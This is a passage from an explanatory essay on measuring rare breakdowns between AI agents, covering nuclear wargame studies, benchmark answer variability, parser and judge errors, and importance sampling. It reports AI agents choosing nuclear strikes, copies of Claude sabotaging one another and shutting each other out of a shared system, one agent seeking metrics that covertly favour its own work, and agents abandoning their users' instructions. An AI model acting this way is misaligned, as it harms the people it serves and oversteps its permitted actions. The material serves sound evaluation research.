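GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 each took no nuclear action in 30 runs, ten in each of the three scenarios. The upper bound on each model's rate of nuclear use is therefore 9.5% of runs for an equal mix of the scenarios and 26% for any one scenario. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm took about 20 nuclear actions per run. Ten runs are more than enough to tell the two versions of GPT-4 apart.

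GPT-3.5's results are harder to interpret. It averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per run in the neutral scenario, or 12 in ten runs. Those 12 could have been spread across all ten runs or come from a single run, so we can't tell from the average how many runs went wrong. The rate per action is even less informative. Only 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, but each run contained more than 500 actions.

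Rivera and colleagues also scored each day by how severe the agents' actions were. In some runs the score rose by more than 50% in a single turn. These sudden escalations were most pronounced for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and much less common for Claude 2.0. The researchers found no reliable way to predict them, so a tester who ended each run after a calm first week could easily miss one.

A jump in the score can also come from milder steps, such as military posturing or non-violent escalation. GPT-4's jumps in the neutral scenario must have come from such steps, because it took no violent actions there. Rivera and colleagues recommend pausing a simulation just before an escalation and rerunning it many times from that point. This would show whether the situation reliably leads to escalation or the original run was unlucky.

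### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each leader assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The leader who chose the more extreme action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

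The table shows how often each model reached each of four escalation levels. Each percentage has a denominator of 14, because a model's game against itself counts once for each side.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
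| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The second row can include models that only threatened to destroy cities, as well as those that launched nuclear strikes, because such threats rank above tactical strikes on Payne's scale.

The last row represents only three games. Gemini chose all-out war once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it had been told that its opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but reached it twice through a rule that simulates accidents by giving each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more extreme. It had issued a final nuclear warning in one of those games and ordered several tactical strikes in the other.

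*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the models' totals include these accidents. Payne explains both cases in the text, but a reader who saw only the table would conclude that GPT-5.2 was the model most willing to start a nuclear war. The accidents are not evidence of what GPT-5.2 would choose. They could help estimate how often crises end in war, but only if real accidents were about as likely as the simulated ones.

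A model deliberately chose all-out war once in 21 games, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 24%. If the two accidents are included, the range is 3% to 36%. All three cases occurred in the six games between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, so the rate may depend heavily on which models play each other.

The same caution applies to events that never occurred. Claude Sonnet 4 never started an all-out war, which Payne describes as a firm limit on its behaviour, but with only 14 games, the upper bound on the share in which it would start one is 19%. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions in about 650 choices. That pattern is striking, but the upper bound on the share of games with a concession is still 13%.

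The clearest difference was between the nine open-ended games, which had a limit of 40 turns, and the 12 games with a deadline after 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use or above in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. If a deadline made no difference to how often GPT-5.2 reached that level, a split this uneven would occur only about three times in 1,000. GPT-5.2's win rate was also higher in games with a deadline, at 75% compared with 0% in open-ended games, while Claude Sonnet 4's was lower, at 33% compared with 100%.

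The deadline may not be the cause, however, because no scenario appears in both groups. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power. The games with deadlines included one scenario in which the side that struck first would probably survive, and another in which defeat meant the end of the player's government. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effects of the deadline and the scenario, but thinks the deadline is the more likely explanation. GPT-5.2 held back even in the first-strike scenario during early rounds that didn't enforce the deadline, which supports this explanation.

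A better test would run every scenario both with and without a deadline. More games of the existing kind wouldn't solve the problem, because there are only seven scenarios. If someone split them at random into groups of three and four, the four most violent would all land in the larger group one time in 35.

Payne says the 21 games are enough to identify major patterns but not to establish robust statistical confidence in every finding, and notes that models could play thousands. The 21 games produced about 780,000 words of reasoning. Showing that deliberate all-out war occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 games would take about 3,000 games with no such war, or roughly 110 million words at the same length per game.

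Even that would not be a bound on how often bargaining breaks down. In these games, one side's territorial gain is the other's loss, and a player can win by launching a nuclear strike. The score therefore doesn't show that both sides would have done better by settling, as they would have in Fearon's examples.

### Hundreds of thousands of single answers

Jensen and colleagues collected far more data, but the models did not interact with one another. Their Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark has 151 scenarios, written by experts in international relations. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis, and the rest concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They placed different countries in each scenario and added sentences that changed its framing, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models each answered every prompt five times, giving 380,560 answers.

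In the escalation scenarios, the model advises a nuclear-armed state and picks one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of these prompts. The figure ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

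A single answer is therefore weak evidence of what a model would recommend next time. The experimenters shuffled the options before every run, which may explain some of the disagreement, but probably not much. Models chose each position between 17% and 23% of the time, close to the 20% expected if order had no effect.

A model that gives the same answer in five runs may still answer differently in another. If it departs from its usual answer 10% of the time, it has a 59% chance of giving that answer five times in a row.

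The large total can also create false confidence about rare answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using nuclear weapons in 29,580 answers to escalation prompts. If those answers were independent, the upper bound on how often it recommends them would be about 0.01%. But the answers come from only 76 scenarios, and if the scenario largely determines the answer, the upper bound is 3.9%.

These figures are also rates per answer, not per episode. In a benchmark question, an expert has already written the crisis, the model makes one choice and nobody responds. In an interactive episode, the agents' choices help determine whether a crisis arises, and each agent reacts to the other's moves.

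Suppose a model recommends a nuclear strike in 1% of its answers. If an episode contained 20 independent decisions of this kind, the chance of at least one strike would be 18%. The real figure could be much lower, because agents that settle early never face the later decisions. It could be higher if one hostile move leads to another. In Payne's games, opponents responded to 73% of conditional threats by continuing at the same level or escalating.

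GPT-5.2's results differ sharply between the two studies. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its answers to the benchmark's escalation prompts. In Payne's games, it chose a tactical nuclear strike on the last turn of a contest over minerals, reasoning that it would otherwise certainly lose, and it ordered several such strikes in the regime-survival scenario. The two studies differ in many ways, so interaction alone may not explain the gap. But a tester relying on the benchmark would have badly underestimated how often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in the games.

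The main benchmark's fixed options are another limitation because they cannot record conditional offers, which are central to bargaining. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. The models usually proposed a combination of the listed options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Jensen and colleagues state that single multiple-choice questions do not approximate how anyone would use these models.

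### Three agents with conflicting instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment closer to everyday work. The experimenters told three copies of one Claude model to each rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. The experimenters watched for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

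All the models tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent shut the others out of the system.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on after four hours.

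Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. With 120 episodes per model, chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

About two of Mythos 5's episodes (2%) ended without a truce, which is compatible with a true rate between 0.2% and 6%. But in some others, one Mythos 5 agent shut the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. The breakdown rate is therefore above 2% if any use of force counts as a breakdown, and could be close to 100% if any sabotage counts.

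A truce didn't always give each user what they had asked for. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the losing agents abandoned their instructions. One agent looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version. Whether these truces were better for everyone depends on how much each user valued their chosen language compared with having a working program.

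All 120 episodes repeat one scenario with copies of one model, so they give a fairly precise estimate for that situation but very little information about other disputes or agents from other developers.

### Provoked conflict and everyday conflict

The ranges in the table assume that runs are independent, except the range for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which counts only scenarios. Where the outcome never occurred, the table gives the 95% upper bound.

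| Study | Runs behind the result | Scenarios | Outcome | Compatible true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues, 2024 | 30 | 3 | Nuclear action by GPT-4: none | Up to 9.5% of runs |
| Payne, 2026 | 21 | 7 | Deliberate all-out nuclear war: 1 | 0.1% to 24% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues, 2026 | 29,580 single answers | 76 | Nuclear use recommended by Claude Sonnet 4.5: none | Up to 3.9% of answers |
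| Anthropic, 2026 | 120 | 1 | No truce between Mythos 5 agents: about 2 | 0.2% to 6% of episodes |

None of these rates estimates how often conflict would occur in everyday use, because the designers chose situations that would provoke it. Even the neutral scenario in the 2024 wargame, which has no initial attack, includes one nation that wants to expand its territory by all available means, including military intervention, and another that refuses to recognise a rival's independence. In Payne's regime-survival scenario, players are told that "all options must be considered" when the alternative is national annihilation.

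Designers may also adjust a scenario until it produces escalation. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states through a border crisis and avoided war. Earlier studies had led League and Dawson to expect escalation, so they raised the stakes and gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. This is a sensible way to look for triggers, but a conflict rate measured after such changes would depend partly on how extreme the designers had made the scenario.

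Changes that seem much smaller, such as which country a model advises, can also matter. In the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. The overall average gives each scenario equal weight, but nobody knows how often such crises would arise or which countries would face them.

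The simulations estimate only the chance of conflict after particular provocations. To estimate the everyday rate, a developer also needs to know the share of encounters that involve a provocation and the chance of conflict in all the others. If the chance of conflict after a provocation is 2% and one encounter in 100 involves a provocation, provoked conflicts occur about 200 times in a million encounters. If only one encounter in 10,000 does, they occur twice in a million. Unprovoked encounters could then account for most of the conflicts, since a conflict rate as low as 1 in 100,000 among them would add another ten per million.

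A developer who doesn't know how common provocations are can often reasonably treat the provoked rate as a ceiling, but this works only if ordinary encounters are less dangerous, which isn't guaranteed. Agents might handle an obvious crisis carefully and still come into conflict over an ambiguous instruction in a routine task. In Anthropic's experiment, three requests to rewrite the same program were enough to cause conflict.

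## Errors in recording breakdowns

The accuracy of an estimated breakdown rate depends on how accurately the episodes are labelled. Experimenters can read every transcript in a small study, but in a large one they usually use a program to identify which episodes ended in agreement. The program may be a parser, which searches the text for set words and numbers, or another language model used as a judge. Both make mistakes, and when breakdowns are rare, the mistakes can easily outnumber the breakdowns.

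### Agreements that a parser missed

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had pairs of agents divide 100 units of each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as much as the second, and the other had the opposite preference, so a deal could always benefit both. In one condition the agents negotiated in ordinary prose, and a parser looked for the word "ACCEPT" on a line of its own. The parser marked 3 of 30 runs as failures.

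The experimenters then read those three transcripts. In the first, an agent had confirmed a split of 60 and 40 units but never wrote "ACCEPT". In the second, "ACCEPT" was on the same line as the split. In the third, an agent made a new proposal and accepted it in the same message. The first two failures were therefore agreements that the parser had missed, and counting them correctly lowered the failure rate from 10% to about 3%.

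An earlier run with a buggier parser recorded a 30% failure rate for a small version of Llama. This made it look much less reliable than a second model, which failed in 7% of runs. Most of that gap disappeared when the experimenters fixed the parser and reran the test.

Parsers can also record deals that never happened. If this parser had looked for "ACCEPT" anywhere in a message, it might have recorded the third run as a deal, although the other agent had agreed to nothing. The audit could not find such errors because it covered only the runs marked as failures.

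A method's sensitivity is the share of real breakdowns it flags, and its specificity is the share of other episodes it leaves unflagged. If the 27 recorded agreements were real, the parser left 27 of 29 agreements unflagged, a specificity of 93%. With so few runs, the true figure could be anywhere from 77% to 99%.

### False alarms at low rates

If the true breakdown rate is $p$, the recorded rate is on average

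$$p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)\times(1-\text{specificity}).$$

The first term is the real breakdowns the method catches, and the second is the false alarms. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and a parser has perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 99.9%. In a million episodes, it flags all 100 breakdowns, but also about 1,000 episodes that had no breakdown. The recorded rate is about 11 in 10,000, and about 91% of flagged episodes are false alarms.

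| True breakdown rate | Recorded rate per 10,000 | False alarms among flagged episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 110 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 91% |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 99.9% |
| Zero | 10 | 100% |

The recorded rate can't fall below about 10 in 10,000, however rare breakdowns become and however many episodes the developer runs. The zero-failure test requires 2,995 episodes with no recorded breakdowns to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. This parser would raise about three false alarms in that many episodes, so even agents that never broke down would have only a 5% chance of passing.

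Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calculates how selective a flag must be, with tools that predict violent crime by defendants awaiting trial as the example. If a fraction $p$ of cases are real, at least half of a tool's flags will be right only if the rate at which it flags real cases is at least $(1-p)/p$ times the rate at which it flags other cases. If 3% of defendants go on to commit such a crime, this ratio has to be at least about 32, while existing tools reach about 2 to 6. By the same formula, breakdowns that happen once in 10,000 episodes require a ratio of at least 9,999.

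Suppose a judge model gives each transcript a risk score from 0 to 100. Pollanen proves that rescaling such scores doesn't help, because it leaves the order of the cases unchanged. The developer can raise the threshold for a flag, but will then usually miss more real breakdowns.

Companies that monitor rare events already face this problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. Pinterest writes the model's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms, while keeping the share of missed violations within limits. It also treats a sudden rise in the recorded rate as suspect until it has relabelled the same items and experts have checked those that affect the estimate most.

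When a language model acts as the judge, a program still has to parse its verdict. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), seven models gave 52,500 verdicts, of which 5.8% were unreadable. The smallest model accounted for most of these. If a judge of negotiations gave unreadable verdicts at a similar rate, counting them as breakdowns would swamp a true rate of 1 in 10,000, while dropping them could hide the real breakdowns.

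### Correcting the recorded rate

If the developer knows the sensitivity and specificity, the formula for the recorded rate can be solved for the true one:

$$\hat p = \frac{\text{recorded rate} - (1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, from a 1978 epidemiology paper. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. People label a calibration set, and the developer uses it to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

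In the example, the correction subtracts 10 false alarms per 10,000 episodes from the 11 flags and leaves 1, which is the right answer. But because the two numbers are nearly equal, a small error in the specificity has a large effect on the estimate. If the developer believed the specificity was 99.95%, the estimate would be 6 in 10,000, and at 99.88% it would be negative.

Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that the estimator often gives negative results and treats a test's accuracy as known when it is only estimated. One convention is to replace negative results with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when the recorded rate is below its classifier's false-alarm rate of 3.2%, which is based on three errors in 94 hand-labelled cases. Such a zero means the rate is too low for the method to measure,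 so real cases may still exist.

Running more episodes doesn't solve the problem. Lee and colleagues show that with unlimited machine-labelled data, the remaining uncertainty comes entirely from the calibration set. If people label 10,000 episodes that ended well, the standard error of a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is about 3 in 10,000, three times the breakdown rate the developer wants to measure. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the breakdown rate would take about 10 million hand-labelled episodes. Labelling a million random episodes by hand and counting the breakdowns would give the same precision without the parser.

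Other methods estimate the rate from the hand-labelled sample and use the machine's labels only to adjust that estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports simulations in which one of these methods was more stable than the Rogan-Gladen estimator when the judge was poor. But in the example here, that method would reduce the hand labelling needed by only about 9%, because most of the parser's flags are false alarms.

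Calibrating a judge on one agent and reusing the result for others is also risky. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions, using judges that told right answers from wrong ones much better for one model than for the other. Correcting both models' scores with a single calibration could lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model is better. A parser could cause the same problem if one agent usually writes "ACCEPT" and another writes "that works for me".

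### Telling failed deals from impossible ones

Even a completely accurate record of agreements doesn't give the breakdown rate, because in some episodes no deal is the correct outcome. In *TERMS-Bench*, for example, a flawless negotiator would make 1,200 deals in 1,800 episodes, a deal rate of 66.7%. An agent that missed 200 of those deals but made 200 others that harmed one side would have the same deal rate.

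Zhang and colleagues avoid this confusion by deciding in advance whether each episode allows a deal. The simulator picks a middle price and a gap, then uses them to set each side's limit. Suppose the middle price is 100 and the gap is 20. If the episode allows a deal, the buyer will pay up to 110 and the seller will accept at least 90. If it doesn't, the buyer will pay only up to 90 and the seller wants at least 110. They report the agreement rate for episodes where a deal was possible separately from the false agreement rate for episodes where it wasn't.

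For each of the 12 models that made no false agreements, the upper bound on the false agreement rate is 0.5% if the episodes are independent. The simulated counterpart never accepts a price beyond its own limit, so a false agreement can happen only if the model under test does. The rate could be higher between two language models, since either might make this error.

An agent can also avoid a false agreement without noticing that no deal is possible, because the counterpart may walk away first or time may run out. The benchmark therefore logs who ended each negotiation and how. It also counts serious rule violations, such as an agent offering a price beyond its own limit. GLM-5.1 committed at least one such violation in 1.3% of its episodes, although it made no false agreements.

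### Breakdowns that nobody flagged

Reading every flagged transcript removes the false alarms and is often more practical than a statistical correction. In the earlier example, it means reading about 1,100 transcripts out of a million. But it can't reveal the breakdowns the parser missed.

Suppose about a million episodes include 100 breakdowns, and the parser flags only 80 of them. Readers who check every flag will confirm those 80, but the other 20 are among nearly a million unflagged episodes, or about 1 in 50,000. If someone read 1,000 unflagged episodes at random, the chance of finding even one missed breakdown would be about 2%.

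*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026), a study of automated triage, reports two figures for this type of error: the share of real events that the system releases without review, and the rate of real events among released cases. In the example these are 20% and 0.002%, so the second figure looks reassuring even though the parser misses a fifth of all breakdowns.

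Missed breakdowns also weaken a clean record. If a parser with a sensitivity of 50% flags nothing in 3,000 episodes, the upper bound on the breakdown rate is 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. If the sensitivity is unknown, the clean record gives no useful bound.

### A workable procedure

The first step is to make agreement easy to record. In Albayaydh and Zhao's structured format, an acceptance is a separate type of message that identifies the task, the turn and the exact offer. In *TERMS-Bench*, agents choose "offer", "accept" or "reject" in a field separate from their prose. A program can then record a deal without interpreting ordinary language.

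A fixed format can change how agents negotiate, so the measured rate applies only to agents that use it. The format may also cause failures. In another of Albayaydh and Zhao's tasks, three agents had to use a strict format to agree on how to divide five jobs, and they succeeded once in 24 attempts. The experimenters hadn't saved the transcripts, so they could only infer the cause. Developers should therefore keep full transcripts and count malformed messages separately from refusals.

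Acceptance messages also don't show whether an agent used threats or sabotage. To detect these, the developer needs a log of each agent's actions. The log also needs to record what caused the outcome, because some outcomes are accidental. Payne's totals for GPT-5.2, for example, include two wars that began through simulated accidents.

Next, people read every flagged episode and a random sample of unflagged ones. The developer should mix the two groups so that readers don't know which episodes the parser flagged. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tested a classifier of AI security incidents against 1,200 human-checked records. There, too, people recorded their judgment before they saw the classifier's. The classifier's labels were correct between 13% and 93% of the time, depending on the category. A developer who counts impasses, delays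 and uses of force should therefore check accuracy separately for each.

The sample of unflagged episodes needs its own size calculation. Suppose a developer has 100,000 independent episodes and wants to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 break down. The parser flags 120, and readers confirm 20. The developer can split the 5% chance of error equally between the breakdowns the parser catches and those it misses. The upper bound on the rate of caught breakdowns is then 3.1 in 10,000, which leaves 6.9 in 10,000 for missed ones. To show that missed breakdowns are rarer than that, readers need to check about 5,330 random unflagged episodes and find no breakdowns. Allowing for one breakdown raises the sample to about 8,050, and the developer has to choose this rule before the audit starts.

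This takes more reading than the alternative without a parser, where 2,995 episodes would support the same claim if none of them broke down. But if 2 in 10,000 episodes break down, a random sample of 2,995 would contain less than one breakdown on average, while the parser found 20 that the developer can study.

A developer can check sensitivity with less work by planting known breakdowns among the episodes, for example by telling one agent to refuse every offer. If the developer plants 59 breakdowns and the parser flags them all, the developer can be 95% confident that the parser catches at least 95% of similar breakdowns. Real breakdowns may be harder to recognise, especially if the agents part politely or seem to agree on terms that they understand differently, so the random audit is still necessary.

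## Estimating rare breakdowns by importance sampling

Rare breakdowns are hard to observe even when the labels are accurate. If one episode in 10,000 breaks down, a test of 1,000 episodes will contain no breakdowns 90% of the time. Importance sampling addresses this by drawing troublesome cases more often than they occur and giving each one less weight. Pollsters do something similar when they interview extra people from a small group and scale down the weight of their answers. Owen (2018) points out in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that the method can make an intractable problem easy when done well, but can also give estimates with infinite variance.

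### How reweighting recovers the true rate

Let $f(x)$ be the probability of an episode $x$ in ordinary use, and let $B(x)$ be 1 if the episode ends in breakdown and 0 otherwise. The developer draws episodes from a different distribution $g$, the proposal distribution. The breakdown probability can be written in terms of either:

$$p = \sum_x f(x)\,B(x) = \sum_x g(x)\,\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}\,B(x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over episodes drawn from $g$, with each breakdown multiplied by the weight $W(x) = f(x)/g(x)$. The developer can therefore draw $n$ episodes from $g$ and calculate

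$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W(x_i)\,B(x_i).$$

This estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is exactly $p$, as long as $g$ gives some chance to every breakdown that could happen in ordinary use. If $g$ leaves out a kind of breakdown, running more episodes will not reveal it.

Suppose that one negotiation in 1,000 is of type H, with a narrow bargaining zone and a final deadline. These negotiations break down 10% of the time and no others do, so the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. The developer draws half the test from type H and half from the ordinary distribution. Type H now makes up 50.05% of the test instead of 0.1%, so each H episode has a weight of about 0.002. All other scenarios come up half as often as usual and have a weight of 2. A test of 1,000 episodes produces about 50 breakdowns, so the estimated rate is about $50 \times 0.002 / 1{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000.

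### How much the variance falls

The variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_x \frac{f(x)^2 B(x)}{g(x)} - p^2\right],$$

compared with $p(1-p)/n$ for ordinary sampling. In the example, the bracket is about $1.9\times10^{-7}$, while $p(1-p)$ is about $10^{-4}$, so importance sampling cuts the variance about 500-fold. A test of 1,000 episodes gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.3 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need more than 500,000 episodes to be as precise. The smaller test also makes labelling easier, because people can read all 1,000 transcripts instead of relying on a parser.

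The ideal proposal would draw only episodes that break down, in the same proportions as in ordinary use:

$$g^*(x) = \frac{f(x)\,B(x)}{p}.$$

Every episode would then have the weight $p$, so a single draw would give $p$ exactly. But the developer can't use this proposal, because it requires knowing $p$ and which episodes will break down.

A practical proposal can fall short of the ideal in two ways. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate them in a formula for the variance:

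$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{D}{r}\right].$$

Here $r$ is the share of test episodes that break down, and $D$ measures how unequal the weights of those breakdowns are. In the example, $r$ is about 5% and $D$ is zero because every breakdown has the same weight, so the bracket is about 19. A proposal that made breakdowns more common but gave them very unequal weights could be worse than ordinary sampling.

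### A type of scenario that the developer missed

Now suppose there is also a type K, which the developer doesn't know about. It makes up 1 in 2,000 negotiations and breaks down half the time, perhaps because the two agents interpret a common contract term differently. Type K adds 2.5 breakdowns per 10,000 negotiations, so the true rate is 3.5 in 10,000.

| Scenario type | Share of ordinary use | Share of the test | Weight | Chance of breakdown |
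|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.1% | 50.05% | 0.002 | 10% |
| K | 0.05% | 0.025% | 2 | 50% |
| All others | 99.85% | 49.925% | 2 | 0% |

A test of 1,000 episodes has an 88% chance of containing no type K breakdowns. If it contains none, the developer finds about 50 breakdowns, all of type H, and again estimates a rate of about 1 in 10,000, with an interval of 0.7 to 1.3 in 10,000. The interval is narrow, but the estimate is less than a third of the true rate.

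If one type K breakdown does appear, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 21 in 10,000, which is six times too high. The method is still unbiased, because the occasional large overestimates balance the frequent underestimates. But the bracketed term in the formula from Yang and colleagues has risen from 19 to about 4,080, almost entirely because of the unequal weights. The true variance is now about 40% higher than with ordinary sampling, though the developer's estimate of it will usually be thousands of times too small.

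Choi and Glynn (2025) analyse this kind of failure mathematically in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*. They show that when the proposal is poor and the sample too small, the estimate settles on the probability of a smaller event contained in the event of interest. Here, that smaller event is a breakdown of type H. The sample size needed to avoid this can grow exponentially with the mismatch between the proposal and the ideal proposal.

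Drawing half the test episodes from the ordinary distribution provides some protection. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, recommends including the ordinary distribution in the proposal because this limits the weights. With half the episodes drawn this way, no weight can exceed 2. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a similar mixture to calculate a high-confidence bound on a system's failure probability. Drawing only type H scenarios would have cut the apparent variance about 1,100-fold instead of 500-fold, but type K could never have appeared.

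The number of ordinary episodes limits this protection. If about 500 of them contain no breakdowns outside type H, the 95% upper bound on the rate of all other breakdowns is 0.6%, or 60 in 10,000. The developer could then report that type H contributes about 1 in 10,000 and everything else at most 60 in 10,000. Importance sampling greatly reduces the number of episodes needed to measure known dangers, but not the number needed to rule out unknown ones. Lowering the second figure to 1 in 10,000 would still take about 30,000 ordinary episodes, the same number as without importance sampling.

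### What the weights can reveal

Analysts usually check the weights before trusting an estimate. The most common check is the effective sample size, which *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) gives in a form equivalent to

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ if all weights are equal and approaches 1 if a single episode dominates. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026) also records the largest weight as a share of the total. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) combines the effective sample size with the width of the confidence interval and the average weight, which should be close to 1.

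The test that misses type K passes all these checks. The effective sample size is about 500 out of 1,000, the largest weight is 0.2% of the total and the average weight is about 1. These figures would be the same if type K never broke down, because the weights depend only on how often each scenario comes up.

Checking only the weights of the breakdowns doesn't help either, because it can warn the developer about a missed type only after that type has appeared in the test. All 50 breakdowns have the same weight, so their effective sample size is the full 50. If a type K breakdown then appears, it accounts for 95% of the total weight and the effective sample size falls to 1.1.

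Several researchers warn against relying on such checks. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, argue that the usual formula rests on so many assumptions that it is hard to consider it even a reasonable approximation. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) notes that weighted samples can look reliable by these standards even when the proposals are flawed. Yang and colleagues use the effective sample size to guide their method, but say it can't certify that the test has covered every way a failure could happen.

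Estimating the variance from the test results has the same weakness. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that an analyst who stops when the estimated variance falls below a chosen tolerance will probably do so within a number of samples that depends only on the tolerance, however difficult the problem is.

### Learning where the breakdowns are

The developer in the example already knew about type H, perhaps from bargaining theory. The cross-entropy method instead learns a proposal distribution from test results. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) is the standard introduction.

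The developer chooses a family of proposals that are easy to sample from, such as all possible mixes of deadlines and bargaining zones. The method then looks for the member $g_\theta$ that is closest to the ideal proposal $g^*$. It measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

$$\sum_x g^*(x)\,\log\frac{g^*(x)}{g_\theta(x)}.$$

This still contains the unknown $p$, but $p$ only rescales the part that depends on $\theta$, so it doesn't affect which proposal is best. The developer can therefore run $N$ episodes from the current proposal and choose the $\theta$ that maximises

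$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} W(x_i)\,B(x_i)\,\log g_\theta(x_i).$$

If each scenario is a list of separate settings, the solution is simple: the new frequency of each setting is its weighted share of the breakdowns. Kim and colleagues apply the method to language models in these steps:

1. Start with the ordinary distribution.
2. Draw cases from the current proposal and run them.
3. Give each failure its weight, the ordinary probability of the case divided by its current probability.
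4. Calculate each setting's share of the weighted failures.
5. Move the proposal a tenth of the way towards those shares.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for ten rounds.
7. Mix the result with the ordinary distribution, which supplies 10%, 30% or 50% of the cases, and calculate the final estimate.

Suppose type H is again the only source of breakdowns, and a first round of 20,000 ordinary episodes contains two. Type H then makes up 100% of the weighted breakdowns. Moving its sampling frequency a tenth of the way from 0.1% toward 100% raises it to about 10%, and the next round produces about 200 breakdowns. Any comparison with ordinary sampling has to count the episodes in these rounds.

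If a round contains no breakdowns, the proposal can't improve. A common solution is to score each episode by how close it came to failure and shift the proposal towards the worst few per cent, raising the threshold each round until it reaches actual failures. *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo* (2021) describes this method, which uses intermediate levels as staged simulation does. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) applies it to self-driving cars and usually sets the cut-off between 1% and 20%. In bargaining, the score could be the number of negotiating rounds before agreement, but this would be misleading if the worst breakdowns happen when one agent walks away early.

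The cross-entropy method can also reduce how often we sample the scenarios that are most important to find. If type K exists but only type H breaks down in all ten rounds, the frequency of type K falls by a tenth each round, to about 35% of its ordinary level. A first round of 20,000 ordinary episodes would probably prevent this, because it would contain five type K breakdowns on average. But it would still have about an 82% chance of missing a type that causes one breakdown in 100,000 episodes.

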